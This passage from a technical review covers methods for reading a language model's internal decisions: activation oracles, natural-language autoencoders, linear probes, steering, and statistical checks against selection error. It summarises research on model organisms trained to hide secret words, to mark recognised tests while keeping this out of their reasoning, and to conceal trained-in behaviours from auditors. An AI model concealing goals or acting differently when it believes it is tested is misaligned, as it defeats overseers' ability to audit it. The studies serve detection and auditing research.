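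The wording of the question matters too. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Driving is the only sensible answer because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. Jo then used a public oracle to look for the recommendation in the activations at layer 18.

For the first check, which should have been easy, Jo took 16 responses that recommended walking, gave the oracle the activations from the tokens that stated the recommendation, and changed only the question.

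| Question to the oracle | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

A researcher who asked only the first question might have concluded that the activations didn't contain an answer that was already in the text. Jo suggests that choosing between two options is closer to what the oracle was trained to do than making an open prediction. Each wording needs its own check on activations whose content is known.

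A question with two options also forces an answer from the oracle when the activation contains neither. On unrelated prompts, the oracle chose "drive" in 19 of its 23 clear answers. But on activations from just before the model stated its recommendation, it chose "walk" for 15 of 22 responses. Jo takes this as preliminary evidence that the model was already leaning towards walking.

The oracle's reading was a poor forecast of the model's recommendation, correct for at most 11 of the 22 responses. Six responses recommended driving, and the oracle chose "walk" for five of them. Jo's explanation is that walking is the model's default and that longer reasoning occasionally overrides it. But the oracle may only have detected a question about a short trip. The control prompts can't rule that out because they were about unrelated subjects such as philosophy and recipes. A better control would be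 a similar travel question for which the model reliably recommends driving.

### Blind spots after fine-tuning

An oracle can also learn to omit information. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). Some copies gave hints about the word without saying it, and others refused to reveal it. The researchers compared several decoders on activations from layer 18 while the model wrote its response.

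A linear probe identified the secret word almost perfectly, even when the response was about something unrelated. But the training and test examples came from the same 20 modified models, so the probe may have detected traces of each model's fine-tuning rather than the word itself.

The logit lens mostly detected features common to all responses. Bersia and Gaintseva therefore applied it to the average activation of a modified model minus that of the original model on the same type of prompt. The secret word then ranked high when the model gave hints, but for refusals and unrelated responses its rank was sometimes close to the result with shuffled labels. This method needs many prompts and a copy of the original model, so it can't read a single decision.

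An oracle trained on the original model named the exact word from 93% of hints. An oracle trained on a modified model read that model less accurately than the first oracle did. The table averages results over five kinds of prompt, for models that gave hints and were fine-tuned only on the secret-word task.

| Activations used to train the oracle | Exact word | Exact word or close clue |
|---|---|---|
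| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The word was still present inside the oracles that failed to name it. At layer 33 of 36, a probe on the oracle's own activations identified the word far more often than chance. The probability of the correct word rose again when the researchers removed the changes training had made to the oracle's layers 18 to 23.

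A likely reason is that the secret word affected every training activation but was never the answer to a training question, so the oracle could ignore it without increasing its training loss. NLAs could have a similar weakness, since the reconstructor's bias can supply anything constant even if it is missing from the text. In agents, a decoder could easily ignore an instruction or goal that is always active. Before using a decoder to look for an unknown secret, researchers can check for this problem by giving the model a known one and testing whether the decoder reports it.

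### Different decoders at the same token

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) compared three types of decoder on a decision that the model doesn't explain. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its response when it recognised a test, and to keep any mention of testing out of its reasoning. The sign's presence or absence labels each response. All the decoders came from the original model, so they had no information about what the sign meant.

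Most of the decoders worked best at a token just before the reasoning began. The table shows the AUROC at that token for the best version of each method. WildChat contains real user conversations, BBH contains reasoning problems, and the other two datasets were designed to study whether models recognise tests.

| Decoder | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
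| Linear probe | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Activation oracle | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

No decoder was reliable across all four sets. The oracle was much worse than the lens on WildChat but clearly better than the probe on EvalAwareBench. The BBH scores mean little because the first word of the prompt, "Answer" or "Make", predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.97. The figures are also somewhat inflated because each row is the best of 10 probes, 22 lens scores or 18 oracle scores.

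The methods read the same token but use different layers. Donnelly and colleagues chose a layer for each probe, averaged the lens over layers 24 to 58 of 64, and tried the oracle at 25%, 50% and 75% of the depth. The best oracle score came from layer 48, at 75%, and also depended on naming "deployment" before "evaluation" in the question.

Given the same activations and question, a copy of the model without the oracle's training scored 0.43 on WildChat, 0.20 on BBH and 0.29 on EvalAwareBench. Scores below 0.5 still carry information, because reversing the two answers would turn them into 0.57, 0.80 and 0.71. The reversed scores all match or beat the trained oracle's. The training may therefore have done more to teach the oracle which answer the activations indicate than to help it extract more information from them. This is still useful, because a researcher without labels wouldn't know to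 reverse the answers.

A low score could mean that the decoder missed the information or that the activation didn't contain it. The model usually made the same choice about the sign when it answered a prompt again, so the prompt largely determines the outcome. But the relevant information could still be at other tokens, and attention might only collect it during the reasoning.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested in *AuditBench* whether decoders help someone investigate a model. They trained hidden behaviours into versions of Llama 3.3 70B and had an automated investigator look for them. For the activation oracle, they read layer 40 of 80 on 50 general prompts and asked about each token five times. For the logit lens, they read layer 50, so the two decoders differ in layer as well as method.

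The investigator found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs using chat alone. Activation oracles beat this baseline on 8 of the 14 behaviours, while the logit lens provided little benefit on any type of model. The oracle was especially useful for finding opposition to AI regulation in one version, where success rose from 1 of 16 runs to 14. On models with the strongest training against confession, however, tools that read or changed activations lowered success by almost four percentage points on average. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator sometimes failed to recognise what relevant evidence meant, so a low success rate doesn't prove that the decoder missed the information.

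### Inferred and invented content

A decoder that is itself a language model may add information the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could draw its own inferences, and that they can't identify which part of an activation led to a particular claim. Linear probes are less able to add information because they only compute a weighted sum of the activation's values.

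NLA descriptions contain some invented details. One description of the rhyming prompt quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which Anthropic notes was not in the text. A description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general subject were more often true than names or quotations, but the overall rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Some oracle answers are also invented. When asked why a model had given a particular reply about electronic locks, one oracle produced an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

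Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make two arguments in favour of NLAs. A verbaliser sees one activation and not the whole conversation, so it has less material to draw new conclusions from. It also receives no question, whereas an oracle's question can suggest a plausible answer. The first argument is weaker at the last prompt token, whose activation may contain a summary of the whole request. The second means oracles face a difficult trade-off, because naming possible answers in the question can suggest one of them, but Jo's question worked best when it named both.

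The researchers also propose several tests:

- **Compare nearby tokens.** When the researchers described each of the last ten tokens of a text, claims that recurred across tokens were more often true.
- **Delete a claim.** Removing true claims from a description increases the reconstruction error more than removing false ones, on average. The difference is too noisy to verify a single claim.
- **Change the situation.** NLA references to being tested became less common, or stayed at the same level, when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. They rose or fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from a representation of being tested.
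- **Edit a claim and steer.** The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its system prompt offered a reward for even ones, which it usually gave. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description produced a vector that made odd answers more common than a random vector did.

The reward edit is stronger evidence than the rhyme edit because it didn't introduce a word for the model to repeat. But Opus's behaviour on this prompt depended on small details, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public service. The changes in prompt realism also don't rule out the possibility that a verbaliser recognises the format of a test from the activation even if the model itself hasn't concluded that the prompt is a test.

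Calculations that a model doesn't write down are a harder test. Researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B to answer about 900 competition maths problems immediately. They then used public NLAs to describe the activation at the last prompt token, about two-thirds of the way through each network, and searched the descriptions for the methods and intermediate values that led to the answer.

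Most of the NLA's descriptions contained at best a few relevant fragments among unrelated methods and numbers. One of the best was for a problem where Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). That description included the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. Of Gemma's 763 wrong answers, only two had descriptions that explained the mistake reasonably clearly.

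Even the good descriptions may not show how the model reached its answer. A verbaliser could recover the problem and the likely answer from the activation, then make up plausible steps between them. The researchers found that the real descriptions had no lower reconstruction error than could reasonably be achieved by text invented from the problem and the answer. They also tried an activation oracle on Qwen3-8B. When the oracle received activations from the problem's tokens, it wrote out a solution even for problems the model had got wrong.

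A control weakened the evidence from steering. The researchers chose 65 of Gemma's wrong answers whose descriptions mentioned an error or an irrelevant idea, corrected the descriptions, and steered with the resulting vectors. This fixed 11 answers. Vectors from different problems fixed 10, so disturbing the activation was almost as effective as correcting the described mistake.

Some of these failures may come from the layer rather than the NLA. In Gemma, linear probes predicted the first token of the answer about 80% of the time at the last layer. At the NLA's layer, they did no better than always guessing "1", which was right 35% of the time. The model may not have computed an answer by that layer, but the probes had little training data and could have missed an answer that was already there.

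## Testing a reading

A probe can score well at the chosen layer and token for reasons unrelated to the model's decision. It may have learned the wording of the requests, the same task may appear in both the training and the test data, or the researcher may have tried so many layers that one scored well by chance. The table lists six checks in the order a careful reader would run them.

| Check | Error it catches | What a good result leaves open |
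|---|---|---|
| Train on shuffled labels | A procedure that gives high scores without any signal | The signal may come from the wording |
| Train a classifier on the text alone | A probe that only detects wording, topic or length | The model's own output may already reveal the label |
| Use the model's next-token probabilities | A probe that adds nothing to the output | The probe may recognise tasks from training |
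| Keep related cases on one side of the split | A probe that has memorised tasks or conversations | The probe may fail on other tools |
| Test on new tools and new wording | A probe that works only on familiar prompts | The model may not use the information |
| Patch or steer, and compare with random vectors of equal length | An effect that any disturbance would cause | Other directions may matter as much |

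The fourth check concerns a choice that the researcher has to make first, because the split must exist before any training.

### Shuffled labels

For the first check, the researcher shuffles the training labels and runs everything else as before. With two equally common labels, the probe should be right about half the time. A clearly higher score means something in the procedure is wrong, for example that the test data influenced the choice of layer.

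*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* applies this check to recorded conversations in which a model acts as an airline's customer-service agent with 14 tools. A linear probe used the activation just before the tool's name to predict which tool the model would call. The test included only tools that a model had called at least ten times, which left five to nine per model. Across five models, the probe's accuracy was 61% to 89%, compared with 8% to 25% when the training labels were shuffled and 18% to 42% when random numbers replaced the activations. Always guessing the most common tool would have been right at most 27% to 57% of the time, depending on the model.

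The activations therefore contain information that helps predict the next tool. But shuffling destroys every link between activations and labels, including the link through wording, so this check can't show what the information is.

### What the text alone predicts

A text-only classifier uses the same examples, labels and split as the probe, but its input is the prompt's text instead of an activation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a method that needs little compute, which the researchers used for a probe that detects unsafe requests. They tried four inputs (single words, words plus adjacent word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and the prompt's length) and compared the probe with the classifier that performed best.

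For an agent, the baseline text classifier should receive everything the activation can depend on. At the last prompt token, that means the tool list, the whole conversation and any earlier tool results. A classifier that receives only the latest request is usually too weak a baseline.

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* shows that the right tool can often be identified from the request alone. On a public function-calling benchmark, the researchers used a small sentence encoder to turn each request into a vector, then compared it with the average vector for each tool. This picked the right tool 81% of the time. The same comparison on last-layer activations from seven models was right 53% to 82% of the time, and only one model did better than the encoder.

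Given this result, the accuracy of the reading is not evidence that it detected a choice. The activations may still contain more than the topic of the request, because two methods can reach the same score using different information. The label contributes to the problem because it is the tool the dataset lists as correct, not the one the model called, and the correct tool can be easy to guess from the request alone, as with a request for the weather in Tokyo.

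#### Deleting the requested tool

To separate the request from the choice, the researchers kept the request fixed and changed the tool list. For each of 15 tools, they ran one request with the full list and again with the requested tool deleted. After the deletion, three models usually picked another tool from the list, 35 times in total. The researchers then tried to predict the replacement by comparing the activation at the last prompt token with the vectors of the 14 remaining tools, first using the activation from the full-list run and then the one from the run with the tool deleted.

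| Layer read | Replacements | Predicted from the new state | Predicted from the old state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A middle layer (58–71% of the depth) | 35 | 16 | 8 |
| The last layer | 35 | 22 | 7 |

Guessing would be right 2.5 times out of 35 on average. When only one of the two states gave the right answer, it was the new state in 18 of 21 cases at the last layer and 10 of 12 at the middle layer. A classifier that reads only the request can't produce this difference, because the request is the same in both runs and the classifier's prediction wouldn't change.

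A classifier that also read the tool list might explain the result, but the researchers did not test one. The new state missed 13 of the 35 replacements even at the last layer. All three models received the same 15 requests, so the cases are not independent and the published p-values of 0.001 and 0.04 are probably too small.

#### One topic, many tools

The airline test controls for topic in another way. Every conversation is about flights and bookings, so a probe that only recognised broad subjects would have little information for predicting the model's decisions.

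The researchers also checked whether the probe depended on the tools' names. They replaced the names with arbitrary tags such as act_A, and a second assignment changed every tool's tag. Probes trained under one assignment were right 57% to 89% of the time under the other, about the same as when training and testing used the same tags. The information the probe reads therefore isn't tied to a particular name.

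The airline test doesn't rule out that the reading only reflects the wording of the conversation. If a customer has just typed a booking reference, a text-only classifier could guess that the next call will look up the reservation. The published controls don't include such a classifier.

Probes on a model's activations can be more accurate than classifiers that use only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for, using 220 requests with misleading surface cues. The probes for Llama 3.1 8B were right on 79% of the targeted labels, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on word sequences or sentence embeddings. Probes that are better overall may still be worse in some categories. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) reports that probes for steps of reasoning beat text-only classifiers overall in three models,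 but that text-only classifiers were slightly better at detecting when a model splits a problem into parts, because models use stock phrases for it.

### What the model's own probabilities predict

The forward pass that produces the activation also produces next-token probabilities, so a probe should predict the label better than those probabilities do. This comparison is most useful when the model may write a sentence before calling a tool, or when the label is something other than the tool call, such as an error.

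The choice of baseline probability can change the conclusion. In the tool-vector experiments, the gap between the two closest tool vectors predicted wrong calls better than first-token probabilities did. But the researchers also tested another baseline, in which they scored the full name of every available tool and took the difference between the two highest scores.

| Model | Wrong calls | AUROC, gap between tool vectors | AUROC, first tokens | AUROC, full names |
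|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 of 495 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13 of 496 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 61 of 455 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 469 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

The gap has no clear advantage over full names in any model, so the activations may contain nothing about these errors that the output probabilities lack. However, the gap is much faster to compute. It takes less than a tenth of a millisecond after the pass over the prompt, compared with 138 to 446 milliseconds for the full names, which is a good reason to use it in a monitor.

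### Related cases

Decision points from one conversation share a user, a goal and most of their text. If some are in the training data and others in the test data, the probe can identify the conversation and output the label it learned for it. Paraphrases and requests built from one template cause the same problem.

The remedy is to assign each group entirely to one side of the split. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) studies what models represent about the letters in words, and assigns whole words to separate sets of data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the two halves of each contrasting pair together. Splitting a pair can even lower the score, because a probe that recognises the task will predict the other half's label, which is the opposite of the correct one.

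The airline probes used a random split with the same mix of tools on each side. The description doesn't mention keeping each conversation on one side of the split, so the 61% to 89% figures may be somewhat too high.

Confidence intervals should account for the same groups. In the main steering experiment of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, steering switched Gemma 3 4B's tool choice in 56% of 210 tool pairs. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval would be 49% to 63%. But each request and each target tool appears in 14 pairs, and when the researchers resampled requests and tools instead of pairs, the interval widened to 35% to 77%.

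A large dataset can also contain very few cases of the label that matters. *PRISM* (2026) covers probes for unsafe actions in tool-calling models, with 2,560 validation responses per model from 11 families of scenarios. The Qwen model produced only two unsafe actions, both in the same family. When the researchers resampled the data to get an interval, 34.9% of the samples contained no unsafe action at all. This is expected, because drawing 11 families at random with replacement misses any given one $(10/11)^{11} \approx 35\%$ of the time. Those two cases therefore give little basis for choosing a layer.

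This problem also affects the probes for wrong calls in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, though to a lesser degree. Qwen3-8B made 84 errors in 750 tasks, and 30% of the tasks were for testing, so the test set had about 25 errors. With so few, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so a difference of a few hundredths between two layers may be noise.

### New tools and new wording

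A deployed agent will encounter tools and phrasings that the researcher never tried. To test for this, the researcher holds out some tools entirely and writes new requests without looking at how the model responds to them.

The tool-vector paper tested steering on three models and three lists of real tools, using one new request per tool, written from the tool's name and arguments before the models were run. Steering led the model to choose the target tool in 6 to 19 of 30 pairs, depending on the model and the list. With a random vector of the same length, or with no edit, the model chose the target at most once. Steering therefore works on new wording, although it fails on many pairs.

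Each transfer test needs its own baseline, because the new data may have a different mix of labels. When Tatsat and Shater moved their probe to a new benchmark, a rule that always predicted a tool call would have done as well or better. A probe can also rank the new cases correctly but misclassify some of them because its old threshold no longer fits. Reporting both the AUROC and the accuracy at the old threshold helps distinguish poor ranking from a poorly placed threshold.

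Using the reading inside an agent is harder still. In the tool-vector study's test on 20 airline tasks, the reading replaced the model's choice of tool whenever the two disagreed. Across five models, the share of tasks completed changed by between −30 and +5 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. One possible reason for the lack of improvement is that the model's own choice is often more accurate than the reading. On the function-calling benchmark, three instruction-tuned models named the right tool at least 90% of the time, while the reading identified it at most 74% of the time.

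### Comparing with random vectors

If a reading passes these five checks, the activation contains the information, but the model may not use it. Patching and steering test whether it does. A large enough edit in any direction can change what the model writes, so the researcher repeats the edit with random vectors of the same length, at the same layer and token.

Random vectors had almost no effect in the tool-vector experiments, but their effect is not always so small. When Gong and colleagues made their call vector 50% longer, a random vector of the new length stopped 16.2% of the calls. A random baseline measured at one strength therefore doesn't apply at another.

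One random vector isn't enough either. If the real vector has a larger effect than all of $B$ random ones, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1}{B+1}$$

so a researcher needs at least 19 random vectors to reach 0.05. For patching, a useful control is to copy in the state from another prompt with the same label, which should leave the action unchanged.

Random vectors are also a fairly weak comparison. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost everything the model uses. *SteerCheck* (2026) adds two stricter alternatives. One picks random directions from among the eight along which the activations vary most. The other starts from the differences $d_i$ between paired activations and averages them with random signs:

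$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i d_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = \pm 1$$

A shuffled-label vector comes from the same data and nearly the same calculation as the real one, but shuffling removes the consistent difference between the two labels. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also tests random vectors matched to the real ones by how much they change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. Across 109 settings, the real directions shifted the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the random, shuffled-label and matched vectors all produced shifts near zero.

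Steering can also test the topic explanation. Across 25 pairs of airline-specific tools, steering switched 52% of the calls in Gemma 3 4B and 44% in Qwen 3 4B. A vector that captured only the general subject could not have switched these calls.

Even a clear steering result doesn't prove that the model uses the exact direction the probe reads, because the steering vector is usually a difference between average activations, not the probe's weights.

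### Selection error

All of these checks assume that the researcher chose the layer and token fairly. Suppose the activations contain no signal and the test set has 100 cases, half of them calls. The accuracy of one probe then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

If 36 independent probes are all guessing at chance, the best of them will score on average about 2.12 standard errors above chance, at $0.5 + 2.12 \times 0.05 \approx 0.61$. A researcher who tries every layer of a 36-layer model and reports only the best one could therefore report 61% accuracy when no layer has any real signal.

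| Independent probes tried | Average accuracy of the best one | Chance that the best reaches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 13% |
| 12 | 0.58 | 29% |
| 36 | 0.61 | 65% |
| 720 (36 layers and 20 tokens) | 0.66 | nearly 100% |

Each layer adds only a little to the state it receives, so probes on neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes and are not independent. If 36 layers behave like five independent ones, the best would average about 0.56. Trying different tokens, classifier settings or, for an activation oracle, wordings of the question also increases the number of attempts.

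Published measurements of the inflation differ a lot. *Character Information in Language Models* puts it at 0.001 to 0.019 with 12 layers per model. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) also suggests a small effect, since the three best layers differed by less than 0.015, but the score was lower on separate test data than on validation data in 9 of 12 models. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reports a larger effect in models trained on recordings of brain activity, where choosing the layer on test data raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 at most. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer appeared to beat the output only because the researchers had picked it on the test data.

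The remedy is to choose the layer and token on a validation set, then score the chosen probe once on data not used to make the choice. With little data, the researcher can use each part of the data in turn as the test set. *Character Information in Language Models* divides the data into three parts, picks the layer for each part using only the other two, and averages the three scores.

If the test data was used to choose the layer, repeating the test on new data with the layer fixed still helps. The tool-vector researchers did this for their peak layers by holding out different requests. In Qwen 3 4B, the vectors switched 89 and 108 pairs on the new requests, down from 125, but the output weights switched only 9 and 33, so the vectors' advantage was real. Gong and colleagues also used held-out pairs both to locate layer 24 and to test their vector. They kept that layer fixed in later tests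 on web search, databases and email, so those results don't depend on the original choice.

A validation set doesn't help if it is unlike the data the probe will be used on. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a general validation procedure picked layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two of its probes. Both layers gave weak or near-chance results on most evaluations, and the paper's main results use layers 22 and 36 instead.

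### A worked search

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants to predict whether a 36-layer model, with reasoning off, will make a tool call during a turn. The model may write a sentence before the call, so the first token isn't enough to determine the label. The researcher takes five decision points from each of 120 tasks, runs each of the 600 points 11 times, and labels it by the majority outcome. This gives 300 points labeled as calls and 300 as answers.

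1. **Split.** Whole tasks go to training (300 points), validation (100) or the final test (200). Ten of the 40 test tasks use tools that appear nowhere else.
2. **Coarse grid.** The researcher trains a probe at four depths and three positions and scores all 12 on the validation set. The positions are the last prompt token (−1), the line break after the word "assistant" (−5) and the marker that closes the user's turn (−9).

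| Layers completed | Position −9 | Position −5 | Position −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 58% | 57% | 60% |
| 18 | 66% | 68% | 72% |
| 27 | 69% | 74% | 83% |
| 36 | 67% | 72% | 80% |

3. **Finer search.** Position −1 with 27 layers completed is the best cell, so the researcher tries six more depths near it. The highest score is 86%, after 25 layers. With 100 validation points, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the neighbouring layers, at 83% and 84%, may be just as good.
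4. **Baselines.** The researcher trains a text-only classifier on the full prompts and sets a threshold on the probability that the first token opens a call. Repeating the whole search with shuffled labels gives a best validation score of 57% on average, but only 50% on the test set. The seven points between them are selection error.
5. **Final test.** The researcher scores the chosen probe and both baselines once on the 200 test points.
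6. **Steering.** The difference between the average call and answer activations in the training data gives a vector. The researcher sets its strength on the validation set, then adds it at the chosen point on the 100 test cases that normally end in an answer. Twenty random vectors of the same length serve as the comparison.

The next table shows two ways this could turn out.

| Result | Outcome that survives | Outcome that fails |
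|---|---|---|
| Best validation accuracy, 18 settings | 86% | 85% |
| Probe, final test | 164 of 200 (82%) | 158 of 200 (79%) |
| Text-only classifier | 142 of 200 (71%) | 156 of 200 (78%) |
| First-token rule | 146 of 200 (73%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Lead over the better baseline (95% interval) | 9 points (1 to 17) | 1 point (−6 to 8) |
| Probe, test points with new tools | 39 of 50 (78%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |
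| Calls caused by the steering vector | 61 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Calls caused by random vectors | 3 on average, 7 at most | 4 on average, 9 at most |

The interval comes from the points on which the probe and the baseline disagree. In the outcome that survives, suppose the probe alone is right on $b = 32$ points and the first-token rule alone on $c = 14$. The lead is $(32 - 14)/200 = 9$ points, with a standard error of

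$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{46 - 18^2/200}}{200} \approx 3.3 \text{ points}$$

This treats the 200 points as independent, but five come from each task. If the results within a task have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 4 \times 0.1} \approx 1.18$, to 3.9 points, which gives the interval in the table. At a correlation of 0.3, the interval would include zero.

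In the first outcome, the researcher can say that the activation predicts calls better than the prompt's text or the first-token probability, and that changing the activation changes the action. With 20 random vectors, the steering result has a p-value of $1/21 \approx 0.048$. The expected accuracy on similar data is 82%, not 86%. The result wouldn't show that the decision forms at layer 25 in particular, and 50 data points are too few to say how much accuracy falls with new tools.

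In the second outcome, the probe's 79% accuracy is almost as good and far above the 50% expected by chance, but a classifier that uses no activations does equally well. The probe is also close to guessing on new tools, and the steering vector causes no more calls than the strongest random one. The weak steering doesn't prove that the model ignores the information the probe reads, since the vector may point in the wrong direction. But the researcher has no evidence that the probe reads a decision, and the other classifier makes the same prediction with less computation.

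The researcher can go back and try another layer at this point, but the 200 test points will then have influenced a choice and become validation data. The researcher will need new test tasks to test the new choice.

### What to report

Small details of the prompt template can change the results. The prompts in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* open the JSON call with two braces instead of one, a side effect of how the code fills in the template. Repeating the runs with one brace changed the number of switched pairs by between −3 and +9 out of 210. Reading one model's activations with tool vectors from a related model also worked much worse when each model used its own template.

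A report should also state how it counts layers and how it breaks ties between them on the validation set. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) states that it counts layers from one, excluding the starting vector, and chooses the earlier layer in a tie.

A report on the invented search would need at least these entries.

| Detail | Entry |
|---|---|
| Template | The model's own chat template, with the assistant header, reasoning off and no text added to the start of the answer |
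| Exact token | Position −1, the blank line after the empty reasoning block |
| Layer convention | Residual stream after 25 of 36 layers, before any further normalisation |
| Label | Whether most of 11 runs contain a tool call anywhere in the turn |
| Decoding settings | Sampling at temperature 0.7, with at most 1,000 tokens per turn |
| Split | By task: 60 for training, 20 for validation and 40 for the test, 10 of them with new tools |
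| Selection rule | Highest validation accuracy among 18 settings, with ties going to the earlier layer |
| Baselines | Shuffled labels, a text-only classifier on the full prompt, the first-token probability and 20 random vectors of equal length |
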